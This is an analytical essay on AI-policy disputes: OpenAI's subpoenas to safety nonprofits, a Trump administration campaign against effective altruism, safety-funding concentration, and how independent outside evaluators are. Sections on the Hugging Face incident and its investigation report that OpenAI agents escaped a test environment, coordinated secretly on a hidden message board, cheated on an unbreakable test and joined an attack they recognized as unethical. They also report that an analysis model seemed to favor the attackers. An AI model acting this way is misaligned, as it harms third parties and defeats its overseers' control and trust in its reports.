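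Of the four groups in the table, only Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, according to Page. All four had publicly opposed the restructuring, so opposition explains OpenAI's choice of recipients better than involvement in the lawsuit does. Page had an interest of his own because he had worked with several of these groups on one of the open letters, which he disclosed.

### What OpenAI asked for

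Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of documents OpenAI sought so that people could "judge for themselves". The list contains nine requests, and its references to "You or ENCODE" suggest that it comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally.

| Request | Documents sought | Had to involve Musk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Musk's role in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2, 3 | Coordination and communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
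| 4 | Musk's donations, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and any change to it | No |
| 7 | SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Musk's role in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | The February 2025 offer and any other bid for OpenAI | Partly |

The Future of Life Institute, which got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency, appears in the second and third requests alongside OpenAI's commercial rivals.

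The subpoena to Johnston asked for all of The Midas Project's funding sources, everything it had on OpenAI's governance, and documents on potential investments in OpenAI, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. The subpoena to LASST asked about two California bills, AB 501 and SB 1047. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 almost a year earlier.

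### What a third-party subpoena can require

A third-party subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony from a person or organization that isn't a party to the lawsuit. In US federal courts, a lawyer for either side can issue one without a judge's approval, so receiving one doesn't mean a court has found the demand reasonable.

The limits on subpoenas come mainly from two rules. Rule 26(b)(1) requires the material to be relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) applied this rule in another dispute between OpenAI and Musk's companies. Rule 45 requires a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena that demands privileged material, allows too little time or imposes an undue burden, according to an order published by FindLaw.

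The cheapest way for a small nonprofit to resist a subpoena is to send a written objection, usually within 14 days. It can then withhold the documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order their release. The two sides' lawyers can also negotiate a shorter list of documents. If that fails, the nonprofit can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena or limit who may see the documents, but going to court costs more.

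An advocacy group can also argue that having to name its donors and contacts would violate its First Amendment right of association. Mowshowitz thought this argument applied to several of the requests, though he called his legal analysis amateur and wrote it with help from OpenAI's chatbot.

Encode sent an objection. Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to it.

By these standards, the requests about Musk's money and his role in founding Encode were reasonable. Requests 6 and 7 were unreasonable, because Encode's emails to a legislator about whistleblower protections have no bearing on whether Musk harassed OpenAI. The request for all funders is harder to judge. A donor can give through an intermediary, and the nonprofit might not know the original source, so asking only about Musk could miss donations from him. But OpenAI could have limited this request to large donations made since the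 lawsuit began, and offered to let only its outside lawyers see the names.

### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He found it odd that a safety organization would side with Musk, and he noted that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, had earlier said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest.

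The question is fair. Journalists asked it about the Horizon fellows, and a competitor's money would be a clearer conflict of interest than a grant from a foundation with nothing to sell. But Kwon had little reason to suspect such money here. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, pointed out that most people in AI safety were skeptical of the restructuring. If most safety groups would oppose it anyway, Encode's opposition is weak evidence that Musk was funding the group.

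Page added that Encode's amicus brief already contained funding information. This only partly answers Kwon, since funding disclosures in amicus briefs usually cover who paid for the brief rather than who funds the organization.

Kwon's case against The Midas Project was weaker. He described it as one of several "suddenly newly formed" groups that backed Musk's opposition. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old. He added that it had criticized Musk for running xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Even if a group did form around the time of a lawsuit, the timing would be poor evidence of who funds it.

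Some of Kwon's other answers were more convincing. He said that OpenAI's law firm had used its normal delivery service, that deputies often serve subpoenas as part-time work, and that someone had phoned Calvin to arrange a time. If this is true, the use of a deputy is not much evidence of intimidation, however alarming the visit was.

Kwon also defended the request for "all" documents on SB 53 as standard language that lawyers expect to negotiate down, and complained that critics were focusing on one word. But the request covers documents about SB 53, "including" any that involve Musk, so even without "all" it would extend far beyond him.

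Calvin believed the real purpose was to intimidate people who were trying to regulate OpenAI. The company had a stake in SB 53 and, while the bill was being negotiated, urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice for AI. Kwon called this harmonization and said OpenAI had not opposed the bill. He also said OpenAI had been one of the first to sign the EU code, which would have qualified it for the exemption it proposed.

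This gives OpenAI a motive, but it doesn't establish intent. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them. He had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. His explanation is plausible for what happened in August, but it doesn't explain why Kwon still called the subpoenas "a routine step" in October, after he had read the complaints.

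### Costs and pressure on speech

Page called the subpoenas "an effective tax on criticism of OAI" because lawyers are expensive. None of the groups gave a figure for its legal costs. In a hypothetical case, 40 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour would cost $20,000, a tenth of the budget of a one-person charity that spends $200,000 a year. The same bill would be negligible for OpenAI, which was then worth about half a trillion dollars.

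Johnston, The Midas Project's only employee, later said that insurance brokers had refused to insure his group after news reports about the subpoena. He said that "making them uninsurable" was another way to constrain an organization's speech. This is his own account, and the brokers may have had other reasons. If he is right, a subpoena can damage a nonprofit even when nobody enforces it.

Calvin described the episode as the most stressful period of his professional life. He kept quiet until Newsom had signed SB 53 because, he said, he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill. The subpoenas didn't silence him or Johnston, who both then criticized the company more loudly than ever. But we would be much less likely to hear from a group that did back down, or from an OpenAI employee who decided not to email Encode. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and a search of its supporters'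 messages could well have exposed some.

The most notable dissent came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him with public material, and he warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Because Achiam had professional reasons to stay silent, his criticism is more informative than a rival's would be. Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's work but condemned "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

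### What the courts decided

No ruling on the subpoenas to the nonprofits themselves has been found. There was probably none in Encode's case, because Encode objected, heard nothing back, and then the period for gathering evidence, called discovery, ended. Kwon wrote in October that "Discovery is now closed".

Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June for documents about Musk's offer, and later cited a 9 July order that such material was relevant to the first phase of the trial. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports a related ruling in late August, when a magistrate judge blocked further discovery on the offer and Meta's involvement and said it must wait. The ninth request to Encode therefore had some basis when OpenAI sent it, but much less a few weeks later.

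Calvin also said that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for its general conduct during discovery in the case against Musk. Mowshowitz overstated this somewhat by citing it as a rebuke for these particular requests.

No evidence emerged that Musk had funded Encode or The Midas Project, and both publicly denied it. Kwon acknowledged that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the requested material and had refused other requests, and he complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. The lawyer's denial is stronger evidence than a post on X because lying in a formal response to a subpoena has legal consequences, but it doesn't identify Encode's other donors.

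OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Musk's case was due to go before a jury on 28 April 2026, to decide whether OpenAI's other founders had lied to him about keeping it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. The jury threw out his lawsuit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, and by 22 May Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) referred to OpenAI's "recent trial victory". The verdict concerned promises made at OpenAI's founding, so it doesn't show that the company's suspicions about the nonprofits were justified.

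### Asking and compelling

Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Ignoring a subpoena, however, can lead to a court order and penalties, so even an organization with nothing to hide needs a lawyer. By contrast, a nonprofit can refuse to answer a journalist or David Sacks, who was making his own accusations against AI safety groups in the same months, though the refusal may look bad. Even Ted Cruz's letters to RAND and about GovAI only requested documents.

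OpenAI could issue subpoenas because it was a party to a lawsuit. Encode was not a party, so it had no equivalent way to find out which groups OpenAI was paying.

A subpoena also gives funding information to the wrong people. The main reason to disclose an expert's funding is to let legislators and the public decide how far to trust the expert. California's legislators would have learned nothing from documents handed to OpenAI's lawyers unless OpenAI used them in court or published them. If Encode had published a list of its large donors, legislators could have considered those donors when weighing its support for SB 53, and OpenAI would have learned who they were without seeing any private messages.

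## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

In October 2025, while OpenAI was defending its subpoenas, David Sacks accused its rival Anthropic of frightening the government into regulation that would benefit Anthropic. Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, described a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Over the next year, he and other officials widened the accusation to the effective altruism movement and the nonprofits its donors support.

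### How the campaign grew

Parts of the argument had appeared earlier. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. That September, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee* presented effective altruism as a likely obstacle to Trump's AI agenda, with RAND's Jason Matheny as its main example. An unnamed former defense official alleged that Matheny had set out to "infiltrate" think tanks and government.

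Fox had better evidence than the anonymous official. In a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum, Matheny said that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists and that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". He clearly wanted people who shared his values to enter government, but he said so openly, and most political movements want the same. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny believes policy analysis needs a wide range of views, and that existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI.

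In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported Sacks’s broader claim, made in November 2025, that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion persuading them to.

The campaign became much louder after three events in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. According to DataRepublican, a conservative blogger who traces nonprofit funding, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. His post had more than 170 million views. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI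 endorsed it within hours.

Right-wing influencers on X quickly began tracing the money behind these calls, and DataRepublican says the same movement kept turning up. The administration joined in the following week. On 14 September, Trump phoned a live event of the podcast Sacks co-hosts and told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. The Defense Department also posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. By 17 September, Gold (2026) was describing an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

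Officials had several reasons to target effective altruism. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, points to their fears of losing ground to China and of a slowdown that would sink the stock market. She also notes that 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left. The Pentagon was in a contract dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow "all lawful use" of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm" the military. His complaint fits that dispute better than any argument about extinction.

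### The memo

A memo against effective altruism circulated inside the White House in the week of 21 September, and Axios obtained a copy (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it, so AFP's later description of it as "a White House memo", in Khaleej Times, makes it sound more official than it was. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), from the news agency EFE, attributes the word "globalist" to the memo, but in the Axios report an unnamed source close to the administration used the word when talking about Amodei.

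The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The adviser called these ties "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but did not connect Amodei to any of them.

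The family tie could matter when judging Open Philanthropy's independence from Anthropic. Most of the rest is an accusation of shared ideology. The line about shrimp probably refers to research on how much weight to give animal suffering. DataRepublican cites estimates by the think tank Rethink Priorities that equate 32 shrimp with one human, though she concedes that its researchers deny setting absolute ratios of worth.

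A reader who finds this absurd has some reason to distrust effective altruists' advice on how much economic growth to give up for safety, because that advice depends on values. Finding it absurd is a much weaker reason to doubt their claims about whether an AI system can escape from a test environment, because other people can check those claims.

DataRepublican raises a more serious objection, that effective altruists multiply any chance of extinction by a near-infinite loss and so never have to explain how today's AI would lead to catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of someone who would act on a one-in-a-billion chance. But it doesn't apply to the many researchers who think the chance is at least several percent, because they need evidence for that number, and a skeptic can dispute it.

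### The funding map

Sacks's $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping groups that work on existential risk from AI. Her totals have risen as she has added sources. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she explains that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Including it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In October 2026 she published a total of $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. That total mixes past grants, transfers between organizations and projected commitments.

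The $665 million is the paper value of the cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave the institute in 2021. The coins seem to have been worth about $542 million when sold. Using the lower figure reduces her $1.5 billion to about $1.4 billion. The institute also spent some of the money on subjects other than AI, such as nuclear war.

Transfers can inflate a total much more. The institute gave $162.6 million to the Lightcone Foundation, which later sent $70.5 million back. Someone who added up every payment would get this:

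| Payment | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Buterin to the Future of Life Institute, at paper value | $665.8M |
| The institute to Lightcone | $162.6M |
| Lightcone back to the institute | $70.5M |
| Sum of the payments | $898.9M |
| What Buterin's coins probably raised | $542.2M |

The sum is two-thirds higher than the money that came from outside, and it would rise again each time the institute passed some to another nonprofit. To avoid this, a map's total has to include either only what donors put in or only what the final recipients spent. Weiss-Blatt's total may not include all three of these payments, but any total that includes transfers could count the same money more than once.

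Coefficient Giving's 71% comes to about $2.04 billion, roughly half of what it had given to all causes by late 2025. Global health took the largest share of that giving, so the $2.04 billion probably includes projected commitments that it had yet to spend. That unspent money can't have turned Americans against AI in 2025, though it may affect policy in 2027.

The map is much better evidence that funding is concentrated. The 71% share is close to the roughly 70% that the grant seekers' digest implies for 2025, and a different total would probably not change the share much. Endorsements from groups on the map are therefore less independent than their number suggests.

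As evidence that the donors manufactured public distrust, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The poll does not establish this, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth. A better test would compare current American opinion with opinion in rich democracies where the donors spent little, or with American opinion before the grants began.

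Some of the money pays for persuasion. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarizes a Washington Post investigation of three groups, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, that worked with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. Legislators should know about such a campaign. But the Future of Life Institute's total 2025 marketing budget was $5.8 million, and many of the other grants pay for technical research that most voters will never read.

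Weiss-Blatt also concluded that the movement is "top down". Her own map weakens this conclusion, because it lists hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate. Buterin, one of the donors she names, publicly objected in March 2026 to the political campaigning of the charity he had made rich.

### The Stanford Review's coordination claim

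In October 2026, student reporters at the Stanford Review tried to show directly that effective altruists were coordinating. They argued that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face attack, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Coxon's resignation to gain control of the debate. The connections they drew vary widely in quality.

| Link | Assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, gave organizational support to the letter, which 1,300 AI company employees signed | Documented |
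| The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute support Encode | Documented by Encode's own disclosures |
| The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted | Good evidence that he planned the publicity |
| Encode's Nathan Calvin and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reposted him within 15 minutes | Suggestive |
| Investigators at the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had forum accounts, old jobs, friends and partners in the movement | Association |
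| Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute | Wrong |

Max Tegmark is the institute's president, and Tallinn is only one of its five directors. The error matters because the reporters used Tallinn's supposed leadership of two funders to tie Encode to a single person.

The timing of Coxon's post is their best evidence. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, so it is reasonable to ask how anyone found the post so quickly. Somebody may well have told Calvin and Kokotajlo in advance, or they may have read the Journal interview, which was already online. Even if they knew beforehand, that would mean a few people helped a colleague publicize his resignation. It would not show a plan that also included the letter and two bills in Congress.

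The personal links are weak evidence of coordination because AI safety is a small field with few funders. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of safety organizations have some tie to effective altruism. A reporter investigating any ten would find ties at about nine, whether or not the organizations were working together. The ties would be useful evidence only if coordinated groups had noticeably more of them than uncoordinated groups.

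"Premeditated" is also an odd word for a response to an accident at OpenAI, since the reporters do not say effective altruists caused the accident. Advocates and legislators often keep proposals ready for a crisis. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of an existing bill the same day. Sam Altman, who endorsed Amodei's essay, runs OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode a year earlier.

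The reporters' most useful finding is that Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign committee and the largest to Obernolte's. Voters should know this when the two men propose AI laws, but it is a reason to examine Anthropic's influence on Congress, not old forum accounts.

### Whether Anthropic sought regulatory capture

Anthropic could gain from some safety rules because fixed costs weigh most on smaller rivals, as Deborah Raji argued about licensing in 2023. But California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest companies. A startup with a small model avoids most of them, and OpenAI and Google can afford to comply as easily as Anthropic. Few rivals are large enough to fall under the law but small enough to struggle with the cost.

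A coordinated slowdown could instead benefit all the leading companies. If they agreed to develop new models more slowly and the government held everyone else to the same pace, they could keep their lead and spend less on computing. The quick endorsements from Amodei's rivals fit this version of the charge, but they are hard to explain if Anthropic was trying to gain an advantage over them.

DataRepublican mentions the argument that regulatory capture was happening conveniently just before AI companies sold shares to the public, but the timing seems to count slightly against the charge. Anthropic was preparing for what Curi and Caputo expected to be a record-setting stock market launch. Investors in such a launch pay for growth, so a chief executive who asks to grow more slowly risks a lower share price.

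An industry-funded regulator was probably the proposal most open to capture. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Huang raised concerns about it with Trump and stalled it, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Musk had just endorsed Amodei's essay, so the leading companies do not appear to have agreed on the rules they wanted.

After the contract dispute, the administration also sought to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and some officials began phasing out its models over six months. The White House opposed the company's plan to offer its Mythos model to about 120 companies instead of 50. When some Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

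These losses are weaker evidence of Anthropic's good faith than they look. The supply-chain dispute was about military use of its models, not about safety laws, and a company can pursue regulatory capture and fail. Meanwhile, other officials were trying to give agencies more access to Mythos. Platformer's columnist, who reported much of this, disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes another argument against the charge. He writes that AI companies, Anthropic most of all, discourage their staff from talking publicly about extinction, and that worried employees keep resigning so they can speak. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let them talk. The argument is persuasive against the claim that the warnings are advertising, but less so against the claim that they are meant to achieve regulatory capture,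 because a company might want legislators, but not customers, to hear its warnings.

Anthropic has an interest in how Congress writes AI rules, and legislators should check who any threshold exempts. But there is little evidence that its warnings are a scheme to get such rules. The charge is even weaker against outside experts, who would share in Anthropic's gains only if they or their funders held its shares, as some safety donors do.

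### Sacks' own investments

Sacks had a more direct financial interest in AI policy than most of the people he accused. His venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, manages a multibillion-dollar portfolio that includes many AI startups and a stake in Musk's SpaceX. When he joined the administration as a special government employee, the Office of Government Ethics required the firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings. Hindustan Times reports that some administration officials privately researched his businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

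Nothing in that account indicates that the officials found wrongdoing, and someone who complies with an ethics office's terms has followed the rules. But someone who divests only partly still has some conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks gave up his entire stake in Gray Swan over a bill he could only advocate for, whereas Sacks kept holdings while helping to set national policy. Craft Ventures did not immediately respond to Roytburg's request for comment on his claims about the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

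He left his government job in March 2026 to co-chair a White House advisory council on technology, but he remained influential. In May he persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were unhappy about this, and Trump later signed a shorter version.

The dispute inside the White House also counts against Sacks' explanation of why people worry about AI. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, often argued for more scrutiny of AI companies. None of them is likely to be an effective altruist, and they seem to have become worried as the models became more capable.

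Sacks may sincerely believe that regulation would help China, and his investments don't make Weiss-Blatt's figures wrong. His investments are a reason to check his claims before relying on them, as with any expert with a financial interest.

### The movement's answers

Many effective altruists responded by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attacks as a chance to open up because people had become curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if that means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

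Effective altruism's lack of a leader is a reasonable objection to portraying it as a command structure, but it does not address Weiss-Blatt's point about money, because a movement with no leader can still depend on one foundation. At about the same time, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacked the movement from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that it had given Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth.

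Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired the movement, asked in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* whether the Defense Department had nothing more important to do than oppose it. He cited GiveWell's estimate that donors have sent $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, which will save more than 340,000 lives, at about $7,600 per life. This is a strong reply to the charge that the movement is useless, but it won't persuade the memo's author, who objects to putting foreigners first, and it isn't evidence about whether the movement is right about AI. On AI, Singer notes that Alan Turing was warning about intelligent machines in the 1950s, long before effective altruism had any donors.

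Anthropic responded by distancing itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't "identify with that terminology", and her brother has said he is not a member of the movement. Their denials are weak evidence now that the label is politically damaging. According to Scribner, TIME found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered Sacks most directly, telling Roytburg that wealthy people agreeing that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". He also doubted that the donors had shaped public opinion, since most people were worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern.

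Polls from September 2026 only partly support him. Mowshowitz quotes figures from the Democratic data analyst David Shor in which 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job loss within ten years. But 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival, so fear of extinction was no longer confined to a small movement. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In another national poll, nearly eight in ten favored slowing or stopping its development.

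According to Shor, the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in the week after Coxon's resignation as in the whole previous year. Years of grants had not caused such a fast rise, which is awkward for Sacks's argument. Groups that depend on those grants helped spread the news, so money may have contributed, but voters were reacting to a researcher quitting his job and to AI agents attacking a real company.

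Forlini observes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. This growth can't be attributed to the campaign, because the campaign started at the same time as the news that alarmed people. Mowshowitz sees no sign of the shift in opinion stopping, but he doubts that it is as large as the polls suggest after adjusting for how much the issue matters to voters. Even after the increase, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime.

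## Safety funders and evaluators with ties to AI companies

David Sacks accused AI safety donors of paying people to frighten the public about AI. Other critics worry that the donors would gain too much from AI companies' success. Stan wrote in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If Stan is right, the nonprofits that check AI companies will have the most money when those companies' shares are high. Evaluators also depend on the companies more directly, since they can't study an unreleased model or an accident unless the companies give them access.

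### From share price to safety grant

When an AI company's shares rise, its founders, employees and early investors have more to give. They donate shares, or the proceeds from selling them, to a foundation or donor-advised fund, which then pays a nonprofit to study AI risks. That work may include testing the same company's models.

Anthropic is especially important here because all seven of its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company listed on the stock market in autumn 2026 at a record $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Transformer and Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* give earlier estimates of the pledge, based on Forbes' figures for the founders' holdings.

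| Date | Anthropic's value | Founders' pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | $380B | $37.8B |
| Mid-2026 | $965B | $86.8B |
| Listing, autumn 2026 | $1.5T | $112B |

The pledge's value roughly tripled within the year, although no founder had promised a larger percentage. A 10% fall from the listing price would reduce that value by $11.2 billion, about eleven times what Coefficient Giving was expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

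Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It matches employees' gifts of shares with more stock.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed. According to Stan, he called this a projection and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure in May, $37 billion a year at the low end. The Business Times' *US blockbuster IPOs are creating new millionaires* gives her main sources:

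| Source | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $220B |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $90B |
| Anthropic's matching program | $60B |
| Total | $370B |

For her low estimate, she assumes donors would give away a tenth of this total each year. The total depends entirely on the value of two companies.

Most of the money would go to other causes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety. That would be $2 billion a year, more than the $1.75 billion that the six main safety funders were together expected to give in 2026. If both companies' shares lost half their value and donors kept giving the same proportions, the field would lose $1 billion a year, probably just as investors were losing interest in AI.

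There are good reasons to doubt the larger forecasts. Ben Morton Wright, who runs a philanthropy consultancy, told Spear's that he saw no hard evidence of billions being committed yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Spear's also reports that just over 60 current and former employees had signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10%, equal to a little over 1% of a workforce of 5,300. Early employees probably hold far more stock than recent ones, so even this small group could give a large amount.

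Stan's description therefore fits the coming years better than the past. Coefficient Giving's money has come mainly from Facebook wealth, and a fall in Anthropic's share price doesn't reduce a grant that a nonprofit has already received.

### Which findings would please a shareholder

Damaging news about OpenAI could help a donor who owned Anthropic shares by sending customers to Anthropic. Damaging news about Anthropic would hurt that donor, and so, probably, would a warning that persuaded governments to slow down the whole industry. A donor who cared only about the share price would therefore want evaluators to be lenient with Anthropic and avoid talking about risks common to all advanced AI.

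Safety donors have often funded work that could hurt their own investments. Jaan Tallinn's support for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a pause in AI development, is good evidence that he isn't using philanthropy to protect his Anthropic shares. It is weaker evidence about how his grantees would treat Anthropic compared with its rivals, because a donor can sincerely want stricter rules for everyone and still think one company is the most responsible.

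### The donors' safeguards

Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, which largely addresses the conflict of interest from their personal stake. But the nonprofit is undisclosed, according to KSL, so outsiders can't easily find out whether it funds work on Anthropic or how much of its budget depends on the shares.

Selling the shares and diversifying would break the link with Anthropic, but charities could miss out on a great deal of money if the company kept growing, so keeping the shares may be defensible. Naming the nonprofit and publishing the size of the stake would be a much smaller sacrifice for the couple, and would let readers decide how much to discount the work the nonprofit funds.

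Family ties are harder to deal with. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and was once her brother Dario's roommate, according to The Standard. When a funder's spouse works for a company, the usual remedy is recusal. This works for a grant to the company itself but works badly across AI safety, because nearly any grant for testing models or drafting rules could affect Anthropic. Someone who stood aside from all of them would have little left to do in the field.

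Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, so he no longer makes funding decisions from which he might need to recuse himself. His former colleagues may still be reluctant to pay for work that could embarrass his employer, and divestment can't remove that conflict of interest. The best protection is probably for evaluators to have other funders, so that one foundation's reluctance doesn't stop the work.

### METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

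METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI agents can do, and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Redwood's $36 million grant came from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Coefficient Giving's founders had held shares in OpenAI's main rival, so the grant gave Redwood no obvious reason to be gentle with OpenAI. Redwood's dependence on OpenAI during the investigation is a bigger concern.

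Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms in unusual detail.

| Term | Arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| Payment | None |
| Free use of OpenAI's models | About $400,000 in credits |
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
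| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |
| Direct quotations from the agents' reasoning | Thirty; the private report had over 100 |

The credits were worth a lot, but they were a poor bribe because they paid for computing used to analyze the evidence and gave nobody personal income. OpenAI's control over the scope of the investigation probably mattered more. The investigators did not examine the questions most likely to embarrass the company: how the agents had learned to behave this way, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

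OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior, and the answer was that it had. An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the required way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. This is relevant and may well be true, but it also shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

The final report was still damaging to OpenAI. It described some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating on a hidden message board, and about 700 of them joining an attack they recognized as unethical. An investigator who only wanted to please the company would have written a milder report.

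For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the revision also shows how much the conclusions depended on what the company chose to share.

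The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. There was too much text for three people to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that its analysis often favored the attacking agents uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

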